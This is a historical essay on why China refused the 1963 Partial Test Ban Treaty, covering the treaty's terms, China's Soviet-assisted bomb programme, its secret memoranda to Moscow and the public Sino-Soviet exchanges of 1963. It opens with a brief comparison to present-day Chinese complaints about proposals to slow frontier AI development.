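# China's rejection of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and its parallel in the AI debate

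## Nuclear testing, the 1963 treaty and China's bomb programme

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Moscow in July 1963 and invited every other state to join. China, which exploded its first atomic bomb about fifteen months later, refused. Its government called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the three powers' monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 2026, some Chinese commentators make a similar complaint about proposals to slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given date). They say the leaders want the race to stop while they are ahead.

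### Why a first bomb needs a test

An atomic bomb releases its energy through a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, which frees more neutrons to split more nuclei. Enough of this fissile material has to come together fast enough for many nuclei to split before the heat blows it apart. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. An implosion bomb uses surrounding conventional explosives to squeeze a core to a higher density. Implosion needs less fissile material, but it works only if the shock wave reaches the core evenly from every side.

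Engineers can test most of this in pieces. They can fire the explosives around an inert core and measure how neutrons multiply in an assembly kept safely below the critical point, but they cannot test the full chain reaction without setting off the bomb. A state that has carried out hundreds of nuclear explosions can compare a new design with old data, but a state that has never tested has only its calculations until its first test shows whether they were right.

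An official Chinese history of the nuclear industry, which appeared in English in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), lists the aims of China's first nuclear test. The planners wanted to know whether the theoretical design was correct, the structure was sound and every system in the device worked. They also wanted to measure the yield and the share of the nuclear material that fissioned, and to map the radioactivity. If the device proved "effective", they could test an air-dropped bomb fairly soon afterwards.

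Designers use later tests to answer narrower questions. Fedchenko's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, describes a design that Americans tested in 1948. They suspended the core with a gap around it, so that the surrounding heavy metal gathered momentum before striking it. This compressed the core better, which made the bomb more efficient and allowed it to be smaller.

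A United Nations overview of testing mentions bombs on towers, on barges, under balloons, in tunnels and at depths of more than 2,400 metres. A tower has large advantages for a country new to testing. The device sits at a known height, its crew can reach it until shortly before the explosion, and distant instruments have a clear line of sight to it. High-speed cameras film the fireball, and physicists calculate the yield from how fast it grows. Aircraft collect debris from the cloud, and chemists use the samples to determine how much of the fuel fissioned.

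Most of this is unavailable in an underground test. Engineers first have to dig a shaft or tunnel, install the device and its instruments, and plug the hole well enough to contain the radioactive gas. The depth they need depends on the yield, which the maker of a first bomb does not know. Nobody sees the fireball, and the sensors sit so close to the device that they must send their readings up a cable in the instant before the explosion destroys them. The debris ends up in melted rock, which a crew has to drill back into. Seismographs register the shock, but Fedchenko points out that a reasonably correct estimate of an underground yield requires detailed information, for example about the local geology.

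All four states that had the bomb by 1963 started with tests in the open air. The United States made its first underground explosion in 1951, six years after its first test. Britain took ten years, the Soviet Union twelve and France, which began in 1960, only one. Starting underground was harder but possible, as India did in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Signing the treaty in 1963 would therefore have forced China to cancel the test it was preparing and wait until it could arrange an underground one, but it would not by itself have ruled out a Chinese bomb.

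### The road to a partial ban

Fallout from nuclear tests led to public pressure for a ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, more than double the prediction. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Soviet and Western governments began to negotiate the following year, and for most of the next eight years their declared aim was a ban on all tests.

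The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so the 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion leaves mainly a seismic signal, which experts at the time could not always tell from a small earthquake. American officials feared secret Soviet tests and wanted inspectors on the ground. The Soviet government found such inspections too intrusive, and the moratorium it proposed in June 1957 relied on monitoring stations alone. The technical difficulty was real. Even in 2016, when a worldwide monitoring network was operating and seismologists located two North Korean explosions within days, Fedchenko found no report of the radioactive traces that would have confirmed them as nuclear.

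Before China did so, other governments had based their positions on a test ban on their own testing schedules. British cabinets quietly resisted a ban until Britain had tested its first hydrogen bombs and the US Congress had approved closer nuclear cooperation in 1958. France firmly opposed a ban in the late 1950s, while it was building its first bomb.

### The terms

The treaty, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), has a preamble and five short articles.

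Under the first paragraph of Article I, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion, whether a weapon test or for civil purposes, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. No clause expressly permits underground tests, but an explosion in "any other environment" breaks the treaty only if it sends radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that sets it off. An underground test is therefore lawful if its debris stays within those borders. In the same clause, the parties state that they still seek a permanent ban on all tests, including underground ones.

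The second paragraph of Article I mattered more to a country in China's position. It requires each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a banned explosion anywhere in the world. The Soviet Union could therefore no longer help China with an atmospheric test, even if relations improved. The clause also barred the United States from helping France with such a test.

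Article II requires any amendment to be approved by a majority of all parties, including all three original parties, which gives each of the three a veto. Article III opens the treaty to every state and brings it into force once those three have ratified it. Article IV sets no end date but allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The departing state alone judges whether this has happened. Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic. No article limits the production, storage, transfer or use of nuclear weapons or provides for inspection.

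Negotiators initialled the text in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and the White House released it the same day, according to the source note in an international law journal's reprint, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963). The three foreign ministers, Dean Rusk, Andrei Gromyko and Lord Home, signed the treaty on 5 August. The US Senate consented to it on 24 September and President Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, according to NTI's copy, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963). It entered into force on 10 October, when the three governments deposited their ratifications.

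### Who had tested by August 1963

The figures below come from Fedchenko, who counts tests by calendar year. The 1963 figures don't distinguish tests before the August signing from those after it, so that year has its own column.

| Country | First explosion | Atmospheric, to end of 1962 | Underground, to end of 1962 | Whole of 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 213 | 89 | 4 atmospheric, 43 underground |
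| Soviet Union | 1949 | 219 | 2 | none |
| Britain | 1952 | 21 | 2 | none |
| France | 1960 | 4 | 2 | 3 underground |
| China | none yet | 0 | 0 | none |

The atmospheric column includes a few underwater explosions, and the American figure includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Britain conducted both of its underground tests jointly with the United States in Nevada. On the day the treaty was signed, the American total was between 302 and 349, the Soviet total was 221 and the Chinese total was zero.

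The three powers observed a testing moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. Testing then peaked in 1962, the year before the ban, at 178 explosions worldwide, or nearly one every two days.

Of the 95 underground explosions up to the end of 1962, 89 were American. The treaty banned explosions in the environments where the United States and the Soviet Union had each already set off more than 200 devices, but allowed them underground, where a newcomer would find it hardest to begin. Both countries continued underground after 1963, with the United States setting off another 683 explosions and the Soviet Union 494, some of them for civil purposes. France also stayed out of the treaty, but it was already a nuclear power and so fit poorly with Beijing's phrase about a monopoly of three.

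### China's programme from 1955 to mid-1963

On 15 January 1955, Mao Zedong ordered the development of a nuclear bomb at an enlarged meeting of the Communist Party's Secretariat. He wanted it with or without Soviet help, according to Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*.

The Soviet Union at first helped China's nuclear programme for reasons that had little to do with China's defence. The historians Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, trace this help to the struggle for power in Moscow after Stalin's death. Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes because he expected Mao's political support in return. Soviet help up to 1957 included a research reactor, a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles for physics experiments) and joint prospecting for uranium.

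In the agreement of 15 October 1957, Moscow went much further, promising a short-range missile, the R-2, and a prototype atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1958 a Soviet delegation explained to Chinese scientists in Beijing how to make a nuclear weapon. Soviet engineers also helped with the main sites: a weapons research base in Qinghai province, a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and the test site at Lop Nur in the north-western desert. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) dates the formal founding of the Lop Nur base to 16 October 1959.

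By then Moscow had abandoned its promise of a bomb. In the Chinese account, translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, Moscow had said it would deliver a teaching model and drawings in November 1958. Chinese staff put up buildings for them in under three months, but nothing came. In June 1959 the Central Committee of the Soviet party wrote to its Chinese counterpart, formally refusing to supply technical data on the atomic bomb. Soviet specialists stayed at the plants for another year. Those at Lanzhou left on 3 August 1960, after carrying off or burning some of the important technical data.

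The plant they left at Lanzhou was much more useful than the missing model would have been. Natural uranium contains only 0.714 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs more than 90 per cent. The Lanzhou plant used gaseous diffusion to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Operators pass a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride, through a porous membrane. Molecules that carry uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and get through slightly more often. Each membrane raises the concentration of uranium-235 very little, so an industrial plant links several thousand diffusers in a chain.

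Soviet designers led the plant's preliminary design, and the Soviet Union supplied its equipment. Once the Chinese managers saw in 1959 that Moscow would not keep to the agreement, they rushed to install the main machinery by the end of the year. Workers finished the main building on 18 December. The Soviet specialists judged it too dirty for the equipment and thought cleaning it would take at least another month. More than 1,400 people cleaned it in 24 hours, and the first machines were in place on 27 December. So when Soviet aid stopped in 1960, the plant was "basically completed", while workers at the plutonium reactor had got no further than the concrete base. The ministry in charge suspended the plutonium project and put all its resources into uranium. The plant still lacked uranium hexafluoride, which Moscow was to have supplied for the first period of operation, so two Chinese institutes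 had to improvise small facilities to make it.

Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, argues in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the break with Moscow put China's weapons programme on a successful course, which continued reliance on Soviet help would have made unlikely. This is plausible for the bomb's design, since the Chinese had received a briefing but no blueprint. It is less convincing for enrichment, because it is hard to see where China would have found the uranium for a test in 1964 without a Soviet-designed plant full of Soviet machinery. Even the official history, which is likely to exaggerate China's self-reliance, makes that dependence plain.

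Design work on the bomb began in early 1960 at the Beijing Institute of Nuclear Weapons. The theorists there chose implosion because it needed less uranium and was technically more advanced. They did the first calculations on manual and electric desk calculators, working in shifts around the clock, and later got priority on the fastest computer in the country. By the end of 1962 they had a theoretical design and had completed three main trials, which tested the explosives, the flight of an air-dropped bomb and the automatic control system.

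In September 1962 the ministry's leaders proposed to explode a device within two years. The institute sent its detailed plan to the country's defence chiefs on 10 October. The plan allowed 15 months for the technical design and 21 months for all preparations, with a test in the winter of 1964. The official history calls this schedule "extremely tight". China had set its target more than nine months before the treaty existed, so the test did not begin as a response to it.

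When the treaty was signed in August 1963, China had a bomb design, a trained workforce, a test site and a nearly finished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but no material for a bomb's core. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium on 14 January 1964. Test crews had moved to the Qinghai base early in 1963, although much of it was still unbuilt, and in the first half of the year they fired a series of scaled-down partial assemblies to learn how the explosives behaved. They did not test a complete implosion, even at reduced scale, until November. An American or Soviet official could still imagine that pressure might stop the programme. Had China joined, the treaty would have banned the kind of test that its engineers were a little over a year from carrying out. Chinese leaders had been warning Moscow against such an agreement in private memoranda since 1962.

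## China's private warnings to Moscow, 1962–1963

In the summer of 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was discussing with Soviet diplomats a joint pledge to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear states would promise not to hand over the weapons or explain how to make them, and other states would promise not to make them. The first promise would have changed little for China, since Moscow had already gone back on its offer of a bomb in 1959, but the second would have required China to give up its weapons programme.

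The talks had stalled mainly over West Germany. Moscow wanted the text to name Germany and to forbid transfers to military alliances, because Washington was planning a nuclear force that NATO members would run jointly. On 23 August 1962 the Soviet side dropped both demands and asked only for a ban on transferring weapons to individual states through an alliance. Hilsman (1962), who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in the memorandum *Soviet Tactics in Talks on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons* that an agreement now seemed "within reach".

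On 25 August, two days after that meeting, the Soviet government told Beijing about the talks. In the Chinese account, Moscow said it had answered Rusk's proposal favourably. The American papers support a slightly weaker version. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, from about September 1962, Rusk wrote that the Soviet Union "now appears willing to consider" an agreement, and he was still asking Kennedy for permission to show a draft to the British. So Moscow had moved towards a deal, but there was no agreed text for it to accept.

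### The three memoranda

China answered with a memorandum on 3 September 1962 and sent two more, on 20 October 1962 and 6 June 1963. The dates come from a Chinese government statement of 15 August 1963, summarised in Hughes (1963), *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*. Hughes had by then succeeded Hilsman at the intelligence bureau.

China's nuclear ministry proposed its two-year target for a first test in the same month as the first memorandum. The news from Moscow may have hurried the ministry, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. On 20 October, the date of the second memorandum, Chinese troops attacked India across the Himalayan border, and two days later Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The third memorandum came four days before Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet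 in Moscow to discuss a test ban.

According to Hughes, the Chinese government wrote that it could not tolerate "any sort of treaty" between the Soviet Union and the United States that aimed to deprive the Chinese people of their right to resist American nuclear threats. If the two concluded one anyway, China would issue a statement of its position. Sinha (1964) includes another passage in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, which he wrote for the Indian foreign ministry. In it, the Chinese insisted that Moscow had to respect China's sovereignty and could not "act for China" by promising that China would make no nuclear weapons.

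The two officials' accounts differ on one phrase. Hughes refers to a right "to take steps to resist the nuclear threats of US imperialism", while Sinha refers to a right "to make atomic weapons". Sinha's version is blunter and looks like a paraphrase mistakenly put in quotation marks. He was also writing fourteen months after China attacked his country. Hughes took his wording from the Chinese statement, and Sinha probably did too, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.

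### Who could sign for China

An old rule of international law, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restated in 1969, holds that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. China was therefore plainly right that a Soviet signature on a declaration with Washington could not oblige it to do anything. It is not obvious why China needed to make the point three times.

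Rusk's proposal needed promises from the non-nuclear states themselves, and Hilsman wrote that the United States would not let an agreement take effect, or at least continue, unless China took part. But Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing, which had no place at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the rival government on Taiwan held China's United Nations seat. That left Moscow to bring China in. Rusk told Kennedy in a memorandum that the United States would be in a better position to urge the Soviet Union to press China if Britain and France were also willing to sign. The Chinese government did not know of that memorandum, but its warning ruled out the role the plan gave Moscow, because Beijing refused in advance to let Moscow deliver a Chinese promise or vouch for one.

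Moscow claimed a kind of authority to decide such things for its allies. In August 1963 it argued that Soviet missiles already protected every socialist country, so another socialist nuclear power would add nothing material to the camp's defence. It attached the condition that the camp be "regarded as a single whole". Hughes took the phrase as an implied threat to withdraw the protection from China. If he was right, Moscow's attempt to talk the Chinese out of building a bomb also gave them a good reason to want one.

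Hilsman predicted the refusal on 4 September 1962, when he wrote that China would not be willing to join an agreement that stopped it from building a bomb. The first memorandum is dated one day earlier, but there is no sign that he knew of it. He thought Moscow must know that China would refuse and that it could not force China to sign. He saw one solution for the Soviets, which was for China to explode a bomb first and then join as a nuclear power, giving up nothing. But he thought the chance of an early Chinese test was remote.

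On 27 November, in *Agreement on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), Rusk asked the White House for authority to approach the Soviets again, partly to find out whether they would say if allies such as China would agree. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, passed on the authorisation in a covering note. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin* records Rusk's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the following spring. Rusk handed over a draft declaration and remarked that many countries ought to sign it, "for example the Chinese". Dobrynin replied that the Soviet Union had no joint nuclear force with the Chinese. Rusk then asked directly whether the Chinese would sign, and Dobrynin said he did not know.

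If the Chinese dates are right, his government had by then held two written refusals for about six months. Perhaps nobody had told him, but it is at least as likely that he knew and kept quiet, since a frank answer would have shown Washington that Moscow could not get its largest ally to agree.

Earlier in the same conversation, Dobrynin had said that the only solution was for the Soviet Union and the United States "to keep their monopoly", a word Beijing would soon use in public. The American note-taker recorded this view as the basic Soviet position. Dobrynin was arguing against giving West Germans a share in NATO's nuclear weapons, so the remark is weak evidence of a plan against China. But it shows that a Soviet diplomat could privately describe his government's aim in terms close to Beijing's suspicions.

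### A test ban and non-proliferation as one project

Rusk's pledge would have barred countries without nuclear weapons from receiving them from another state or building their own. A test ban would have made building them harder, since a first bomb needs a test, and it would have forbidden China to test one in the open air. The Chinese government saw the pledge and the ban as parts of a single effort to keep it from getting the bomb.

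The Chinese traced the effort back to February 1956. By their account, Moscow had until then correctly called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, which would have disarmed the Americans as well. Then, at the Soviet party's Twentieth Congress, Khrushchev "divorced the cessation of nuclear tests from the question of disarmament", as the Chinese put it in their statement of 15 August 1963. A ban on tests alone leaves existing arsenals in place. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) quotes the statement at length to check Chinese and Soviet claims against the diplomatic record.

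In a memorandum to the United Nations on 20 September 1957, Moscow separated a test ban from its other disarmament proposals and called on nuclear powers not to put their weapons at the disposal of other states. Less than a month later, by the Chinese account, it agreed to give China a sample bomb. Hughes admitted that he could not see exactly how these two actions fitted together. His best guess was that Soviet leaders thought helping China would not block an agreement with the West and would win China's adherence to it.

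On 22 July 1963, with the test ban almost settled, China's official New China News Agency declared that the Kennedy administration had "made it very clear" that a ban "must be linked with nuclear proliferation", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S.* The agency added that Washington was exploiting the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union to keep China from becoming a nuclear power. It was not far wrong about American motives. Rusk remarked in late 1963 that "95%" of the American interest in a formal non-proliferation agreement was due to China, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

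Beijing's reading is less convincing on how the negotiations were conducted. The non-proliferation talks of 1962 and early 1963 centered on Germany and NATO, and Hilsman concluded that China probably had little or no influence on Soviet tactics in them. Those talks remained deadlocked while the test ban went ahead. The Partial Test Ban Treaty contains no promise not to make nuclear weapons. That promise came only in 1968, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two projects shared an aim and had overlapping effects on a state that had never tested, but their negotiators did not treat them as one package.

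China had earlier supported a halt to testing. According to Sinha, the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told West German correspondents on 10 May 1958 that he supported a suspension. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), an article in *The China Quarterly*, reports that he told German correspondents that same month, apparently in the same interview, that China would make atomic bombs. Sinha regarded Chinese support for such measures as purely tactical and noted that Beijing had never offered to give up building a bomb. An equally simple explanation is that a test ban looked less threatening while Soviet help was still arriving and China expected to receive a finished bomb design from an ally that had already tested many of its own.

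### Two negotiations in one city

By June 1963 the Chinese and Soviet parties had agreed to discuss their wider quarrel in Moscow. On 15 June the Chinese ambassador delivered a long letter on the communist movement to Mikhail Suslov, a senior Soviet party secretary. Peking Review (1963) printed it for foreign readers the following week. In a passage that Sinha quotes, the Chinese party accepted that some disarmament agreement might be possible, but called it deception to suggest that "imperialism will automatically lay down its arms".

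A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping began talks with Suslov's team in Moscow on 5 July. On 14 July, during the talks, the Soviet party published an open letter attacking the Chinese position on war. Clemens opens his study with the letter's best-known line, "The atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle". On 15 July the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, opened the test ban talks in Moscow. For six days the Soviet leadership negotiated with its main ally and its main adversary at the same time. The Chinese delegation had no part in the test ban talks. On 19 July an editorial titled "U.S. Nuclear Fraud Exposed" appeared in China.

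The party talks ended on 20 July. According to Taiwan Today, a magazine hostile to Beijing, the communiqué described this as a recess proposed by China. The talks never resumed. Mao met the returning delegates in person while a crowd shouted "oppose capitulation!" The test ban delegates met for nearly four hours on 22 July while a committee polished the draft, and they initialled it on 25 July.

Clemens concludes that Moscow had decided after 1959 to pursue its own course towards the West whatever China thought, and that fear of China pushed it towards accommodation more than loyalty to an ally held it back. This casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the sequence of events, that the break with China freed Khrushchev to sign. On Clemens's view, the memoranda had little chance of changing Soviet policy, and the failure of the July talks at most removed a last reason for Moscow to be tactful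 towards China.

### How the secret exchange became public

China had warned that it would make its position known, and on 31 July it denounced the treaty in a government statement. The Soviet government replied on 3 August, calling the statement "impudent", as the CIA's *Bloc Survey* (1963) recorded. On 15 August a Chinese spokesman answered by disclosing the private exchange about Rusk's proposal and the three memoranda. He also revealed the 1957 agreement on a sample bomb and said that on 20 June 1959 Moscow had refused to supply one. He charged that the refusal was a gift for Khrushchev to take to his talks with Eisenhower that September.

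The State Department dismissed the statement the same day. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reports that Peking Radio had called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", and that a spokesman described this as propaganda meant to distract from China's isolation. The department denied any collusion, but Rusk secretly hoped that Moscow would press China to sign.

In its reply of 21 August, the Soviet government accused China of publishing classified documents and information about the defences of the socialist countries, and of presenting the facts "tendentiously, in a distorted light". It warned that it would "draw its conclusions", which Hughes read as a threat to stop sharing any military information with Beijing, though he thought little was still being shared. China continued the argument in a statement on 1 September, and the Soviet government published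 *A Reply to Peking* (1963) on 21 and 22 September.

Moscow's complaint that China had leaked secrets implies that the defence documents existed, though it didn't confirm what was in them. Clemens found in 1965 that Moscow had neither confirmed nor specifically challenged the Chinese account of the 1957 agreement. He also saw a problem with the date, because a large Chinese scientific delegation reached the Soviet Union on 18 October 1957, three days after the supposed signing. Later accounts, including China's official nuclear history and the work of Shen and Xia, nevertheless accept that the agreement was made. The statement of 15 August was therefore right about a disputed agreement that Moscow would not openly confirm, which gives some reason to trust its account of the memoranda.

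Other evidence indirectly supports Beijing's account of the warnings. American papers from 1962 independently record the Soviet shift on 23 August and the clause against making weapons, so the talks that China said it was protesting against were real, and the dates fit. In its reply of 21 August 1963, the Soviet government also claimed to have taken measures "more than once" to convince Beijing that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons served all socialist countries, which amounts to admitting that the two had argued about it in private. Moscow presumably held the originals too and could have embarrassed Beijing by exposing an invented document, but Hughes reports no such denial. A copy from a Soviet or Chinese archive would still be useful, because Beijing chose which sentences to publish and may have left out milder passages or offers to bargain.

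China's objection very probably came before its decision to refuse the treaty. It was on paper almost eleven months before the negotiators initialled the text, so Beijing did not invent it afterwards to excuse its refusal. However, the published extracts are mainly about a promise not to make nuclear weapons. They contain no complaint about the exemption for underground tests, which China criticised publicly in the summer of 1963. Before it knew the treaty's terms, Beijing had decided to reject any agreement that would deny it the bomb, but it still had to work out a case against those terms.

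## Beijing's public attack on the treaty, July–September 1963

The Chinese government began its public attack on the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 31 July 1963, six days after the negotiators initialled it and five days before the foreign ministers signed it. Its news agency released a long statement calling the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", and Chinese stations were still broadcasting it on 6 August. The Chinese and Soviet governments went on exchanging statements until late September. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the Chinese text along with the first Soviet reply and a note saying that the document was shameful but that people ought to see how far the Chinese leaders had gone.

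### The four charges

Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963) quotes the statement at length. The magazine was hostile to Beijing and called its position "haughty and irrational", but its quotations match those in the CIA's survey where the two overlap.

The Chinese government made four charges against the treaty. It accused the three powers of wanting to bind the hands of "all the peace-loving countries subjected to the nuclear threat". It said the treaty would consolidate their nuclear monopoly. It accused them of a double standard, because they would go on making, stockpiling and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and the treaty would make this look lawful. It also called the treaty a fraud because people would believe it had made them safer.

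Each charge needs its own evidence, because a treaty can preserve a monopoly without having been designed to, and can be aimed at a country but fail to stop it. Beijing did not separate the charges, and neither did Moscow in its replies, so the exchange looks more like pure abuse than it was.

The Chinese government did not announce that China would soon break the nuclear monopoly. On 26 July Guo Moruo, a senior member of the Chinese parliament, had said that "it will not be long" before it did, but the CIA's analysts noticed that nobody in Beijing had repeated the remark. Perhaps officials saw that promising a Chinese bomb would seem inconsistent with appealing for disarmament.

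### Whom the treaty was aimed at

The statement of 31 July referred to all threatened countries. Three days later the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, was blunter. It wrote that the treaty was obviously meant to tie China's hands and described "a U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple". Much of the evidence that the Chinese press offered showed little more than that the Soviet hosts were cordial. The *People's Daily* ran a picture of Khrushchev embracing Harriman, and the news agency reported that a band had struck up Gershwin's "Love Walked In" as Rusk and Lord Home entered a Kremlin reception with Khrushchev.

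In its statement of 21 September, the Soviet government answered that the treaty imposed "identical obligations on all the parties" and gave none of them a one-sided military advantage. The obligations were identical, but a ban on atmospheric tests restricted a state preparing its first test far more than one that had already carried out more than 200. Beijing was objecting to this difference between China and the two superpowers, which Moscow left out by comparing itself only with Washington.

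Moscow, in turn, accused the Chinese of opposing the treaty because they wanted an atomic bomb at any cost. On 1 September Beijing called this "ludicrous" and quoted a legend whose moral was that dwarfs should not measure the deeds of giants with their own yardstick. By Moscow's account, Beijing also declared in that statement that China would work for a hundred years if necessary to create its own atomic weapons. Moscow was therefore right about the motive. But this doesn't refute the Chinese charge about intent, because a state that wants a bomb is the kind of state a test ban would constrain.

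The Soviet writers also conceded that it was naturally for China to decide whether to develop nuclear weapons, although its allies were entitled to say what they thought. This was close to what Beijing had demanded in its secret memoranda.

### The monopoly and the Soviet shield

An Indian analysis by Sinha, held by the Wilson Center, says one of Beijing's main arguments was that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear power of a single socialist state. On this view, the nuclear monopoly was harmful even if one of its three members was an ally.

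Moscow objected to the word "monopoly". It said that putting the Soviet Union on the same footing as the United States and Britain was "profoundly provocative", since everybody knew whom Soviet weapons served. It added that no other socialist country had announced that it wanted the bomb, because all of them trusted the Soviet missile shield. With these two points, Moscow was in effect arguing that its own share of the monopoly did China no harm, without disputing that the three powers meant to keep the weapons to themselves.

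At a conference against nuclear weapons in Hiroshima on 5 August, Chinese and Soviet delegates argued about whether Soviet nuclear protection still covered China. The Soviet delegate, Yuri Zhukov, claimed that Moscow had "more than once" saved China from attack by Taiwan and had said bluntly that it would use atomic weapons to defend China. The Chinese delegate, Zhu Ziqi, called this an insult and replied that China could not trust that protection.

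A week later the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, took nearly the opposite line in private. He told Pakistan's ambassador that if the United States attacked China, the alliance with Moscow would come into effect, and Khrushchev could not decide otherwise on his own (Wilson Center, *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi*, 1963). Neither remark is good evidence of what Chinese leaders expected, because both men had an audience to consider. Zhu was attacking a treaty that would have kept China dependent on Moscow, and his best argument was that Moscow was an unreliable protector. Zhou was talking to a neighbour who had to judge how strong a friend China was.

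Moscow also had a stronger defence of the monopoly. It argued that if it gave China nuclear weapons, the Americans would arm West Germany and Japan, and "the atomic cancer would spread" across the world. The Chinese had hinted that Moscow could supply its friends while opposing Washington for doing the same. The Soviet writers answered that this would wreck their case against a West German bomb, a reply that is convincing within limits.

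Moscow told Beijing that spreading nuclear weapons was too dangerous to consider, but Hughes, of the State Department's intelligence bureau, noticed that it was telling the West it might do so. In a note of 8 April 1963, Moscow had threatened to take corresponding measures for its "friends and allies" if NATO went ahead with a shared nuclear force. The danger of spreading the weapons is also a stronger reason for Moscow not to give China a bomb than for China not to build one.

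Hughes judged that the treaty "does not retard" the Chinese weapons programme, although it brought Beijing some blame for pursuing one. China was free to stay out, so Beijing's charge that the treaty preserved the monopoly would have applied to China only if it had signed. The charge did apply to other non-nuclear states that signed and might later have wanted a bomb.

### Whether China could afford a bomb

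On 21 August Moscow turned to economics, arguing that China was not yet ready "to produce nuclear arms in any quantity", in the wording of NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. It said that two or three bombs would solve nothing and would exhaust China's economy. Hughes reports that the Soviet writers then argued that once China had a few bombs, its enemies would aim many more at it, and asked whether the Chinese leaders would feel safer "sitting on their own bomb". They advised China to put its effort into general economic and scientific development and leave the expense of nuclear defence to the Soviet Union.

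The September statement went further and was less tactful. It recalled the Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958 campaign to industrialise quickly, which was meant to raise China's steel output from five million tons to between 80 and 100 million in five years. It said the campaign had seriously upset both industry and agriculture. It also quoted Mao as saying in September 1958 that China "need not organise the production of such weapons", given Soviet successes and the high cost.

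If Mao did say this, it is only slightly awkward for Beijing. He had ordered a bomb programme in 1955, and in September 1958 Chinese staff were expecting a Soviet teaching model within weeks. A leader who expects a bomb design from an ally can easily be modest about making bombs. Moscow asked what had changed since then. By the Chinese account, Moscow had broken its promise of a model and withdrawn its specialists.

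Beijing's reply was mostly about pride. It accused Moscow of gloating over China's poverty, which the Soviet writers denied at some length. In October the foreign minister, Chen Yi, complained to visiting Japanese reporters that the Russians mocked China for wanting such costly arms when it was short of trousers. He said China "must have modern weapons" even if nobody there had trousers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*.

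He also acknowledged delays, which he blamed on China's backward industry, and said he expected a test to be "several years" away and mass production to take longer still. The official plan at the time was to test in the winter of 1964, so either he was hiding the schedule or he doubted it.

The numbers in the Soviet argument were stronger than the conclusion Moscow drew from them. Hughes called the argument propaganda but thought it contained "a large measure of truth". A senior Soviet official had reportedly told the Indians much the same, that China might explode a device in late 1963 or 1964 but would find it almost impossible to produce warheads and missiles for many years. A few vulnerable bombs can also invite attack. But the advice to leave the work to Moscow made sense only if China could count on Moscow, and the two governments were accusing each other of betrayal in the same documents.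 A country that thinks its protector may desert it could reasonably spend heavily on a small arsenal. The Chinese leaders could have made this economic case, which was stronger than the remark about trousers.

### What the treaty left alone

Beijing's strongest argument was that the treaty set a double standard. The treaty leaves its parties free to make, store and use nuclear weapons and to test them underground. When American officials dismissed the Chinese disarmament proposal as unrealistic, the *People's Daily* replied on 2 August that "the very words prohibition of nuclear weapons" did not appear in the treaty.

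Moscow did not dispute this. In its August reply it pointed out that the United States had not been constrained before the treaty either, "so nothing new has occurred in this respect", and that the Soviet Union, too, could still test underground, enlarge its stockpile and use its weapons against an aggressor. This would have reassured another superpower, but for a state without nuclear weapons it confirmed the complaint, since both sides of the Cold War now said they would go on arming.

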